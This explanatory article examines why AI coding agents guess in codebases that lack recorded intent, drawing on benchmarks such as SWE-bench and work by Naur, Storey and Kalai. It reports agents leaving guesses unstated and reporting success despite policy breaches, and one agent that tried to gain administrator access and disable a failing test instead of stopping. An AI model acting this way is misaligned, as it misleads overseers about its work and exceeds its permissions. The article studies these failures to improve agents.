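# Why AI coding agents guess in poorly understood codebases, and what missing intent does to their reliability

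## Coding agents, repositories and how the agents are scored

An AI coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it declares a task done. Developers often use agents on existing software, which may be years old and written by many people. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) cites a study by Robbes and colleagues that looked for traces of agents in 128,018 GitHub projects and found them in 22–29%, less than a year after the first practical agents shipped. Old software tends to depend on rules that nobody wrote down, and an agent can break one of them while following a request exactly.

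Suppose a small company bills its customers through a program with a function called `list_invoices`. Customers complain that cancelled invoices clutter their account page, so a developer asks an agent to change the function to leave them out. The agent adds a filter on the invoice's status, runs the tests, sees them pass and reports success. At the end of the quarter, the accountant finds gaps in the invoice numbers on the tax report, which also uses `list_invoices`. The tax office requires every invoice number in sequence, including cancelled ones. Two people at the company knew this, but they hadn't written it down and neither of them made the request. The agent's choice was reasonable given everything it could see, but it lacked a piece of missing intent, which is something the task needs that is in neither the request nor the repository.

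### The agent's loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It acts through a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known harnesses. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a much simpler one that the research group uses for testing. This harness gives the model a command line and a few tools for viewing and changing files. The model takes one action at a time and receives the output before taking the next.

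In a typical run on the invoice task, the harness sends the model the request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, such as a search for every file that mentions `list_invoices`, and the harness runs it and sends back the result. The model opens some of those files and skips others. At some point it stops reading and writes an edit. It runs the project's tests and, if any fail, reads the error messages and edits again until the tests pass. Then it submits the edit, usually with a short summary for the user.

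Each file the model opens adds to the price of every later step, because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. Trivedi and Schmitt give an average of around 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for a single task from one popular test set, most of them text going into the model. The model also has a context window, a hard limit on how much text it can take in at once. When a run outgrows the window, a harness can compress the earlier part into a summary. According to InfoQ (2026), an experimental addition to Codex for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, lets the agent keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows. With a large codebase, the agent still works from a partial reading, and whether it ever opened the code for the tax report may be a matter of luck.

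Training gives the model a working knowledge of programming languages, common libraries and how people usually write code. It may also have learned details of particular public projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark task from the web framework Django whose tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly include. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and it guessed that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

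An agent working on a private billing program has no such help. It has to find out from the repository which functions exist, what depends on them and how the team likes things done. Where it finds no answer, it can still go by what software typically does, such as hiding cancelled invoices.

### What a repository holds

A repository is the stored files and change history of a software project. The files are mostly code. The projects in one widely used test set average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. A repository also holds documentation and tests, which are small programs that run parts of the code and check the results. Comments are notes to human readers inside the code. Each saved change, or commit, comes with a message in which the developer can describe it.

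Sites such as GitHub also store issues and pull requests alongside a project's files. An issue is a bug report or feature request. A pull request is a proposed change with a discussion thread, which a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) either merges into the codebase or rejects. An agent sees these only if the harness gives it access or someone pastes them into the prompt.

Code shows exactly what a program does but little of why. In the invoice case, the code shows that the tax report calls `list_invoices`, but not whether the report needs the cancelled invoices or just happens to include them. A test that expected cancelled invoice 1042 in the report would have caught the agent's change, though the agent might have assumed the test was outdated and changed it too. A comment of a dozen words would have made the intent clear, as would a commit message if the agent had looked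 through the history. People debate the purpose of a change in issues and pull requests, so many reasons appear only there.

A project may have little of this on record. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), who had to turn commit messages and similar records into tasks for agents in *SWE-Bench Pro*, write that commit messages are "often unstructured, incomplete, or entirely missing". In their experience, solving an issue typically takes long exchanges among users, contributors and maintainers, often with screenshots and links. One of their tasks, for the online catalogue Open Library, shows why a stated reason is useful. The program must look up a book on Google Books by its ISBN, and if more than one result comes back, it must log a warning and skip the book to avoid bringing in unreliable data. A reader of the finished code would learn that the program skips such books, but not the reason, which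 would help with the next change.

A request can also omit a limit on the requested change. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in the data-cleaning tool OpenRefine. When a user imported a tab-separated file, the program stripped spaces from the ends of values even with trimming switched off. The bug report described this problem but did not include the requirement that the fix leave unchanged how the same importer handles comma-separated files. Zhou and colleagues established such unstated requirements from the issue, the codebase, the pull request discussion, the developer's fix and its tests. Some of this material did not exist when the request was made, so an agent starting from the request could not have consulted it.

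### Scoring by hidden tests

Most measurements of coding agents follow a pattern that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues set in *SWE-bench* (2023). They began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a GitHub issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each human fix and threw out every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

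For each task the agent gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests that will judge it. Once it submits, the evaluator applies its change and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these tests check whether the agent solved the problem. The second group passed both before and after, and these check that the agent has not broken something else. The agent has resolved the task only if every one of them passes:

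resolve rate = tasks on which all required tests pass ÷ all tasks attempted

SWE-bench gives no partial credit. A task has about 120 tests on average, and failing one counts the same as an empty submission. Some studies do give partial credit. Trivedi and Schmitt report the share of hidden tests that pass, so a nearly correct change gets most of the credit. Evaluators also have to prevent agents from finding the answer. Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes all project history from after the date of the issue, because that history contains the human solution.

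The agent in the invoice case would probably have counted as a success by this measure. A hidden test would confirm that cancelled invoices had gone from the list, the old tests would still pass, and nobody had written a test for the tax report. Breaking an unwritten rule lowers the resolve rate only if somebody has written a test for that rule.

Scores on SWE-bench started very low. Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A keyword search picked out files, and the model wrote its change in a single attempt instead of working in a loop. In almost half the tasks, the search, with room for 27,000 tokens of code, missed every file that the human fix had changed. Even when given the right files, Claude 2 resolved only 4.8%. SWE-agent, an early harness that let a model search and edit for itself, reached 12.5%. Deng and colleagues cite this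 result as a sign that the design of the tools can matter as much as the model. Budgets also matter. In Deng and colleagues' own tests, GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks with a spending limit of $2, compared with 41.8% in their main results.

Many SWE-bench issues could be read in several ways, but the tests accepted only one. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and keep 500 that looked fair. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard benchmark for new models, but it no longer measures what the best models can do. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently, and reported serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, take Python's type hints into account. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description,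 so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the human fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting Verified scores.

SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor built by Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, some of them private code bought from startups. The human fixes average 107 lines across four files. The people preparing the tasks tried to remove ambiguity by rewriting each issue by hand and adding a list of requirements and, where the tests depended on them, the names of functions and classes. Without the requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions.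 That is surely a large part of it, given cases like `get_annotation`, but the experiment cannot separate harmless differences in naming from wrong guesses that a user would have minded.

OpenAI recommended Pro in February but has since withdrawn its support, as it did for Verified. The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because their tests enforce requirements that the prompt omits and nobody could reasonably infer.

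### What agents can do when the task is fully specified

A fully specified request is longer than most people would bother to write. One task that Trivedi and Schmitt wrote for their experiments asks for a label on a timer, so that operators can see at which stage a job failed to launch. The description gives three scenarios and a list of conditions for completion. It even specifies that if an error passes through several layers of the program, the label must name the innermost stage. A developer asking a colleague for the same thing would quite likely have left that detail out.

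The most demanding tests of this sort replace the description with a working program. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR, the agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original as often as it needs to, including to check what should happen in unusual cases. It also has the documentation and sample tests, which Epoch AI says together "act as a precise specification". Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one test out of 2,001. The model may have been trained on the toolkit's public code, though agents also rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation.

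Newer models do well on everyday work too. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 on 21 real tasks in the web framework Rails, running each task three times. The model succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, with a median time of 5.4 minutes.

Agents score lower when grading covers more than tests. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, present a benchmark designed to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. Its grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, including whether the change follows the project's conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. On version 2.0 of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. FrontierCode deliberately uses hard issues,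 so conventions cannot explain the whole gap between these scores and the Rails result.

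## What it means for a codebase to lack intent

The conventions that FrontierCode rewards are part of a program's intent, which covers what the software is for, the constraints it must keep, and the reasons for its design. Maintainers know this intent, but an agent may not. In the invoice program, the unbroken numbering is a constraint and the tax office's rule is the reason for it. Intent is missing only when the task depends on it and neither the request nor the repository states it, so the same program can lack intent for one task but not for another. For example, an agent doesn't need to know the tax office's rule to correct a spelling mistake on the account page.

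### Why reading the code is not enough

In *The Intent Debt*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) imagines a program with a 300-millisecond debounce, a delay that makes the program wait for a pause in the user's input before it acts. A search box with a debounce sends one query when the typing stops, instead of one for every letter. The line of code would be the same whether the 300 was a deliberate choice about how the program should feel to use, the result of a benchmark, or a number that someone typed once and never looked at again.

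Suppose a developer then asks an agent to make the search box respond faster. Cutting the number to 100 is an easy improvement if it was arbitrary, but could take the search down if somebody chose it because the server failed under more frequent queries. An agent can interpret the line correctly and still be unable to determine which case applies.

The problem gets worse as a program grows. Suppose a program has *n* separate behaviours that a developer could change. Depending on the intent, each one either must stay or may go, so there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, or 1,024 for ten behaviours. The program runs identically under all of them, so a developer cannot tell which combination was intended by running it or reading the instructions alone. Names, comments and structure make some combinations much more likely than others.

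In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had three language models write statements of intent, requirements and architecture for 1,000 existing repositories. They had no correct answers to grade against because, they write, code "does not determine a unique architecture, specification or intent". They could not check the statements of intent against what the original stakeholders wanted, so they had another model judge whether the code supported each one. On a scale of 1 to 5, the sections on what the software does scored between 2.88 and 3.75, depending on the model that wrote them, while sections on qualities such as performance and security scored 1.77 to 2.52. The models worked from files such as the README and a map of the code's dependencies, not the full source, which probably explains some of the difference. But code can also meet a requirement, such as a limit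 on response time, without stating it anywhere.

### Naur's argument

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur went further and argued that documents can't fully make up for what the code leaves out. He considered the programmers' own understanding the main product of programming, and the code and its documentation secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows which part of the world each piece of code corresponds to and why it was written that way. They can also see how a new requirement resembles something the program already does, and so where a change belongs.

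Naur argues that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce correct behaviour. Some of these extend the design, while others are patches that gradually ruin it. To tell them apart, a programmer has to see similarities between situations in the world, which Naur compares to recognising a face or a tune. He holds that nobody can reduce this ability to rules, and concludes that no document can hold the whole theory of a program.

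His main evidence is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and access to the original authors, but in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's "power and simplicity". The original authors spotted these at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the original authors' help. About ten years on, the structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it useless.

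This is a single case with no comparison group, and it isn't quite an example of missing intent. The second group had the documentation, which discussed at length the facilities they overlooked, so recording intent may not be enough.

Naur also wrote that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that reviving it from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He allowed that a new team might build a different theory at considerable cost, but thought it would usually do better to start afresh. Barn and Clark object that a program may have several theories, and that people must be able to state a theory independently of the program. If so, a new team or an agent could work from a sound theory that isn't the original one, which would be enough for many changes. It would not help with the invoices, because the tax office's rule is a fact about the world that no theory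 built from the code alone would include.

Sas and colleagues came close to testing revival. They had an agent rebuild 29 Python libraries from documents that models had recovered, along with some of the tests and a list of the names those tests needed. With only the recovered statement of intent, the agent passed 33.7% of the hidden tests. Adding the recovered requirements and architecture raised this to 35.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra documents did help the agent divide the code into modules more like the original ones, raising the match from 0.54 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result can't settle Naur's claim, because the agent ran out of steps in 69% of runs, and because an agent could pass every test without learning why the authors wanted the behaviour.

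### Storey's three debts

Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria, distinguishes three kinds of debt by where they reside in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026). Technical debt, the established term, refers to shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is in people, as gaps in a team's shared understanding of its system. Intent debt is in documents, tests and other records that are out of date or lack the goals, constraints and reasons behind the software. Theory in Naur's sense belongs on the cognitive side, and he would have doubted that records could replace it.

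Storey describes a team of students who were building a product with AI. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but nobody on the team could explain why it had made certain design decisions, and the reasons hadn't been written down, so the team had both cognitive and intent debt. Osmani points out that the debts can also occur separately. A lone developer may understand a tidy program completely but have recorded none of the reasons for it.

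Storey argues in *The Missing Stop Sign* that a project can have high intent debt even if everyone on it knows what they are doing and why. Storey's example is the country crossroads of Ireland, many of which had no stop sign. The locals knew who had right of way, and things went well until a driver arrived from out of town. Similarly, a startup whose members talk all the time may need to write down very little. Its intent is "recoverable from the people, but not from the project itself". Storey compares this debt to an interest-free loan, which can be sensible to take out.

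An agent starts every new session without the team's unwritten knowledge of the codebase. It can still succeed if someone who knows the relevant rule includes it in the request, but nobody did this at the invoice company. Some practitioners think recording intent isn't worth the effort because a team can reconstruct what it needs later. Storey treats the question as open, but warns that recovering intent afterward can be difficult and sometimes impossible.

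### Four conditions that people confuse

When an agent fails in an old codebase, people often blame a "lack of context". The phrase can refer to any of four conditions, each of which can occur without the others.

| Condition | An example in which nothing else is wrong |
|---|---|
| Underspecified request | A developer asks for the due date on each invoice and doesn't give a format. The project's style guide prescribes one. |
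| Repository without recorded intent | No file explains why the tax report includes cancelled invoices. The request states the rule and tells the agent to keep it. |
| Illegible code | A famous open-source program calculates late fees in a function called `f2`, with variables named `a` to `k`. A document sets out the fee rules, and the request is complete. |
| Code absent from the model's training | A company wrote a clear, well-documented program last month in its own framework. The request is complete. |

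A careful agent can do the job in all four examples. Intent is missing when a request leaves out information that the repository doesn't contain either. If the developer had asked only for "the date", the agent could not have known whether to print the issue date or the due date, however good the style guide was. Even thorough records can't cover everything a user may want next.

The remedies differ too. A model that already knows a public project can recall details of it, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's `edit_only`, and good documentation can partly replace that knowledge for private code. Clearer names make messy code quicker to follow, and Trivedi and Schmitt's experiments on code cleanliness are about this problem. But if a developer renamed every variable in the invoice program, the agent would still lack the tax rule. Old private software often has all of these problems at once, so it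 is easy to blame the wrong one.

### Recoverable and unrecoverable gaps

When a request omits something, the gap is recoverable if a competent reader with unlimited time could fill it from the repository's code, tests, documents or change history. A real agent may still miss the answer if it stops reading too soon. The gap is unrecoverable if only a person or a source outside the repository can supply the answer. Missing intent is sometimes recoverable too. If every function in a program records amounts in cents, an agent can infer the rule even though nobody wrote it down.

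The evidence for why code was changed can be scattered across several places. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a commit to OkHttp, a Java library for sending web requests, that removed support for ALPN, which lets two computers agree on a protocol. The commit message gave the goal, "Dropping ALPN support", but not the reason. A comment in the code mentioned a concurrency bug in Android 4.4. Two GitHub issues described the resulting crashes, and one also listed workarounds the developers had considered. An agent that can open the issues could piece all this together, but one that has only the files would learn about the bug and not the alternatives. How much an agent can recover therefore depends partly on what its harness lets it read.

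Sun and colleagues searched the records of 63 commits from five Java projects, including the related issues, pull requests, code reviews and comments. They found the goal of the change for 61 commits, the need behind it for 34, alternatives for only nine, and constraints on the change for none. Some of these changes may have had no constraints worth recording, and the search left out chats and mailing lists. Still, the agent at the invoice company lacked this last kind of information. Sun and colleagues also built a tool that uses a language model to collect scattered reasons. Such tools can find only reasons that someone wrote down. Theirs found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, though only about half of the sentences it picked out were relevant.

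### The OpenRefine case

The gap in the OpenRefine task is harder to classify. The fix had to stop unwanted trimming of spaces in tab-separated (TSV) files without changing how comma-separated (CSV) files were handled. The developer's fix, which Zhou and colleagues reproduce, changed two settings so that the library that reads TSV files kept the spaces. One importer handles both formats, so an agent could instead have edited code that they share.

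OpenRefine's *Changes for 3.4* lists a single option to strip whitespace in "the CSV/TSV importer". The March 2020 commit that added it included tests for both formats and turned trimming on by default. An agent could reasonably conclude from these records that the option should work the same way in both formats, removing spaces when it is on and keeping them when it is off. The agent could also have checked whether CSV had the same bug by importing a small CSV file with trimming off.

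The tests are more specific. The importer's test file runs the same checks on comma-separated and tab-separated input, with the trimming option on and off. A fix that made CSV trim spaces with the option off, or keep them with it on, would fail one of these checks. However, the available copy of the file isn't labeled with a version, and one of its tests shares a name with a test that Zhou and colleagues list for this task. Some of the checks may therefore have been added with the fix, in which case the agent couldn't have seen them.

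An agent could mostly fill this gap by combining the clues. It could even have met the requirement just by being cautious and leaving alone a format that nobody had complained about. But the records contain no reason why CSV had to stay as it was. Zhou and colleagues relied partly on the finished fix, which shows what the developer changed but not whether the maintainers would have rejected a broader fix. The requirement is probably right, but it must have been less definite when the user reported the bug than it looks in hindsight.

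Other questions about the same importers have needed a person to answer them. On OpenRefine's forum, a newcomer asked about a confusing part of the code that supports two styles of importer. A maintainer explained that the project had begun with one style and added the other in a way that kept older code working, but was "not 100% sure" which style had come first.

### Hard cases for the definition

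Odd code may be a bug or a deliberate workaround. In MongoDB's *mongoimport is trimming leading whitespace (including tabs) from every input record*, a user reported that the database's import tool removed all whitespace from the start of each line, including the tab that marks an empty first column in a tab-separated file. The user thought it was probably a bug but added that one programmer's bug is another's feature. The code gave no reason for the behavior, either because a developer intended it but didn't record why there, or because it was a mistake.

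Osmani describes an agent that deletes a guard clause, a check that makes a function stop early in certain situations. Afterwards, nobody can say whether the program needed the check. The definition of missing intent assumes that somebody once had a reason for the code. If nobody did, the agent lacks a decision, and someone with the authority to make it has to do so now. Even the history of a line may not show whether it is needed, because users can come to depend on behaviour that began as an accident.

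Tests can preserve accidents too. Suppose the invoice program rounds each item before adding up the total, and a developer wrote a test by copying the program's output. The test will fail if an agent rounds only at the end, even if the law requires that, because the test records what the program did when the developer wrote it. Osmani gives the opposite case, in which a change passes every test but breaks something users rely on, because the tests captured the old behaviour but not its purpose. A test is a statement of intent if its name, a comment or a linked issue gives the purpose. Otherwise it is only evidence, and an agent has to weigh it against everything else it finds.

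Sometimes a repository contains a stated intent that the code contradicts. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Tours*, reports finding this in her own project after an evening of fast work with AI. She had given each team of students its own site and database, but an older design record, still marked as accepted, contradicted that and would have misled a new collaborator who trusted it. The agent's best clue is usually the change history, since a comment or record older than the code it describes may well be out of date. Here the history would have correctly pointed to the code over the record, but nobody could have learned from the code that Storey meant the separate databases as a stopgap and planned to move all the teams into a single database later.

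## Why an agent guesses instead of asking or stopping

A new colleague who found Storey's outdated design record would probably ask her whether to follow the record or the code, but an agent usually picks one and carries on. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from coding tasks and found that models almost never asked about them unless the prompt encouraged questions. The usual explanation combines four claims: a language model can always produce a plausible answer, nothing in the files shows that a rule is missing, training and tests reward finished work, and many agents run with nobody to ask. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

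### Guesses, inferences and stated assumptions

A guess is a choice among readings that the available evidence leaves open. An agent that records amounts in cents because every existing function does so is making a justified inference. If half the functions use cents and half use euros, and nothing explains the difference, any choice the agent makes is a guess, even if it turns out to be right.

The evidence for an inference can come from outside the repository. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had a parameter called `edit_only`, which was a good reason to use that name. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw Qwen 3 Coder also fill gaps from its own knowledge, and they warn that these correct assumptions may have inflated its score. In a private codebase, filling gaps this way would produce more guesses and fewer inferences.

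A guess becomes a stated assumption when the agent reports it to the person who gave the task. In the invoice case, the agent could have written, "I assumed that nothing else that uses `list_invoices` needs the cancelled invoices." The developer might then have checked with the accountant. A silent guess is one that the agent doesn't report. For *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners who write specifications for agents. One complained that the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". Claudino and colleagues add that once the code exists, it is hard to tell which assumptions came from the developer and which from the agent. The next person to read the code may therefore mistake a silent guess for the developer's intent.

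### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *q* the cost of a question that settles the matter. A right guess costs nothing and a wrong one costs *L*, so guessing costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Asking costs *q* whatever the answer turns out to be. The agent should ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *q*

Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of being right, a wrong guess would take five hours to find and repair, and a question would take 15 minutes of people's time. Guessing would lose 0.2 × 5 = 1 hour on average, and asking would take only 0.25 hours, so the agent should ask. It should guess only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − *q*/*L* = 1 − 0.25/5 = 95%. If a wrong guess took only one hour to find and repair, guessing would lose 0.2 hours on average, slightly less than asking would take.

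Tasks often have more than one gap. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when to ask, and each of its tasks has three to five independent gaps. If an agent faces four independent gaps and has a 0.8 chance of guessing each one right, its chance of getting all four right is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so it would get most such tasks wrong.

If the gaps are correlated, the chance of a flawless result changes. For example, if all four guesses depend on whether the company's prices include tax, the agent gets all of them right or all of them wrong, and its chance of a flawless result goes back up to 0.8. It still makes 0.8 wrong guesses per task on average, but they all fall in the same one-fifth of tasks. Asking also becomes more worthwhile, because one question settles all four gaps. At the opposite extreme, where no two guesses are ever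 wrong together, the chance of a flawless result would be only 0.2, though it is hard to think of a realistic case.

### A plausible answer is always available

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The model can continue any request and files it receives, and after a request for code, the likely continuation is code. A compiler stops when it meets an undefined name, but a language model has no comparable mechanism that stops it when it lacks a fact.

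Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason why some of these continuations will be false. They compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. A language model can be used as a judge by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability, so a model that judges badly must also write false statements. Under their assumptions, the rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate of misjudgements. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays are the worst case because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. A private company's unwritten rules don't appear in the training data at all.

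This part of the explanation is close to true by definition, but it doesn't explain why agents prefer guessing, because "I don't know" and "Does anything else depend on cancelled invoices?" are also plausible continuations. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong.

### Whether the files show that a rule is missing

An agent gets an error message when it misspells a function's name, but often gets none when it breaks a company's policy. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) reports on an agent that worked in an ERP system, the kind of software that companies use to manage stock, orders and accounts. The system rejected badly formed data but let through poor choices and breaches of policy, and the agent almost always reported success. In one case, it wrote code on the assumption that damaged LED boards must be stored in a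 fridge, though nothing in the system supported this. The paper suggests that agents learn from programming tasks to treat a job as done once the code runs, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

An agent can detect some gaps, though it may have to start work to find them. One of Trinh and colleagues' database tasks asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Claude Opus 4.6's questions uncovered 61% of the planted gaps in these tasks when it could inspect the databases and look up business rules, and 11% when it had only the task description. In many vague requests, an agent can notice a term that no file defines. It can't notice an unwritten constraint like the rule about invoice numbers in this way, because neither the request nor the files refer to it.

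Agents sometimes keep going even when they have clear evidence that they need help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took solvable repair tasks and broke the environment, for example by making the source folder read-only. They ran eight models and marked the step at which each run had produced enough evidence that the agent needed outside help. In the cases that did need help, 98.6% of runs reached that step, but 33.5% went on until they hit a limit, usually 80 steps. One agent had the evidence by step five but went on to try to gain administrator access and disable the failing test. These agents had clear instructions and lacked permissions, so the result is about stopping in general, not missing intent, but it suggests that better detection alone wouldn't be enough to make agents stop.

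### How scoring favours a guess

Consider a test that gives 1 for a change that passes and 0 for everything else. An agent that guesses gets an expected score of

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

An agent that stops or ends its run with a question gets 0. Guessing is therefore never worse than stopping, and it is better whenever *p* is above zero. The loss *L* doesn't affect this comparison, however large it is.

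Kalai and colleagues make this argument about language models in general. They show that under all-or-nothing grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. They compare models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns no points. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know".

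They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A guess then has a positive expected score only if *p* exceeds *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and an agent with an 80% chance of being right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should stop. To match the 95% threshold in the five-hour example, a benchmark would have to deduct 19 points for a wrong change.

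One of several objections to applying this argument to coding agents comes from Kalai and colleagues' own discussion of its limits. In their theory, whether an answer is an error depends only on the prompt and the answer. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones doesn't count as an error, because the user's meaning wasn't in the prompt. Missing intent is this sort of hidden context, so their account of how false statements arise in the first stage of training doesn't cover it. Their argument about scoring still applies, because it only requires a test-taker who is unsure what the grader will accept, and an agent facing hidden tests is unsure in this way.

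Unlike a student in an exam, an agent can also search the code and run experiments to improve its odds before committing to an answer. Kalai and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to settle the question. But an agent can guess and report that it guessed. Hidden tests check only the code, not the summary, so a guess scores the same whether or not the agent reports it. The scoring argument can therefore explain why agents guess, but not why they leave their guesses unreported. At most, it shows that the score doesn't reward reporting them.

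Companies may reward other things in training besides passing tests, and even if they didn't, a model might not learn the best strategy for passing tests. The argument shows that the pressure is toward guessing, but only experiments can measure how strong it is.

### How SWE-bench Verified removed the unclear tasks

The original SWE-bench contained many tasks in which a sensible developer would have asked a question. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` parameter and asked whether they were missing something. An agent had to decide whether this was a bug or intended. The hidden test passed only if the agent's code gave a deprecation warning, a notice that the parameter would soon be removed, in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent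 couldn't see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible.

To find such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python. Three of them rated each task under review from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on whether the tests rejected valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and removed any task that scored a 2 or 3 on either scale. By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified issues and 61.1% had unfair tests. These and a few other problems eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI drew SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

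The true share of underspecified issues may be lower than 38.3%, because a single strict reviewer could get a task removed and OpenAI called the filter "likely to be overzealous". The percentages also imply that at least 31.1% of all tasks had both problems, or about four-fifths of the underspecified ones. The overlap makes sense if an issue allows several readings and the tests accept only one.

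OpenAI wanted to know whether models could solve well-defined problems, so it was right to remove the poorly defined ones. But this left the standard benchmark with few tasks in which an agent ought to ask, so a good score was almost no evidence of how an agent behaves when it lacks information. Where an unclear task remained, a lucky guess earned full marks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* argues that the requirements in SWE-Bench Pro's prompts often include details of the human fix that no test checks. An agent given that much detail has even less reason to ask. Researchers who wanted to study guessing had to remove information from the tasks.

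### What experiments on training show

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of reward directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small models on about 40,000 maths competition problems using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They then gave the models questions with no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. The trained models gave that reply on 0% to 16% of these questions, depending on the model and the test set. All four had given it more often before the training.

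In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the model must identify it from the average of the rest. Shi and colleagues deleted the information about where the list starts. A model with ordinary training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. This is much like an agent that guesses a missing requirement and delivers working code.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Three of the four models now declined to answer 70% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, including factual questions unlike anything in the training. The fourth model, which was the smallest, improved much less. The models usually lost a few points of accuracy on solvable problems, and up to ten on one set of only 40 problems. The same training method therefore suppressed or restored declining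 to answer, depending on what it rewarded.

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) comes closer to the agent's situation, because the model had to gather information over several turns before it answered. The reward depended only on the final outcome. During training the reward went up, but the model's measured ability to seek information stalled or got worse. The model was again small, with seven billion parameters, and neither task involved software.

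Rewarding models for asking instead of guessing also works in coding. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for well-aimed questions, it asked better ones and completed more tasks. *Abstain-R1* (2026) proposes rewarding models that decline to answer and identify the missing information.

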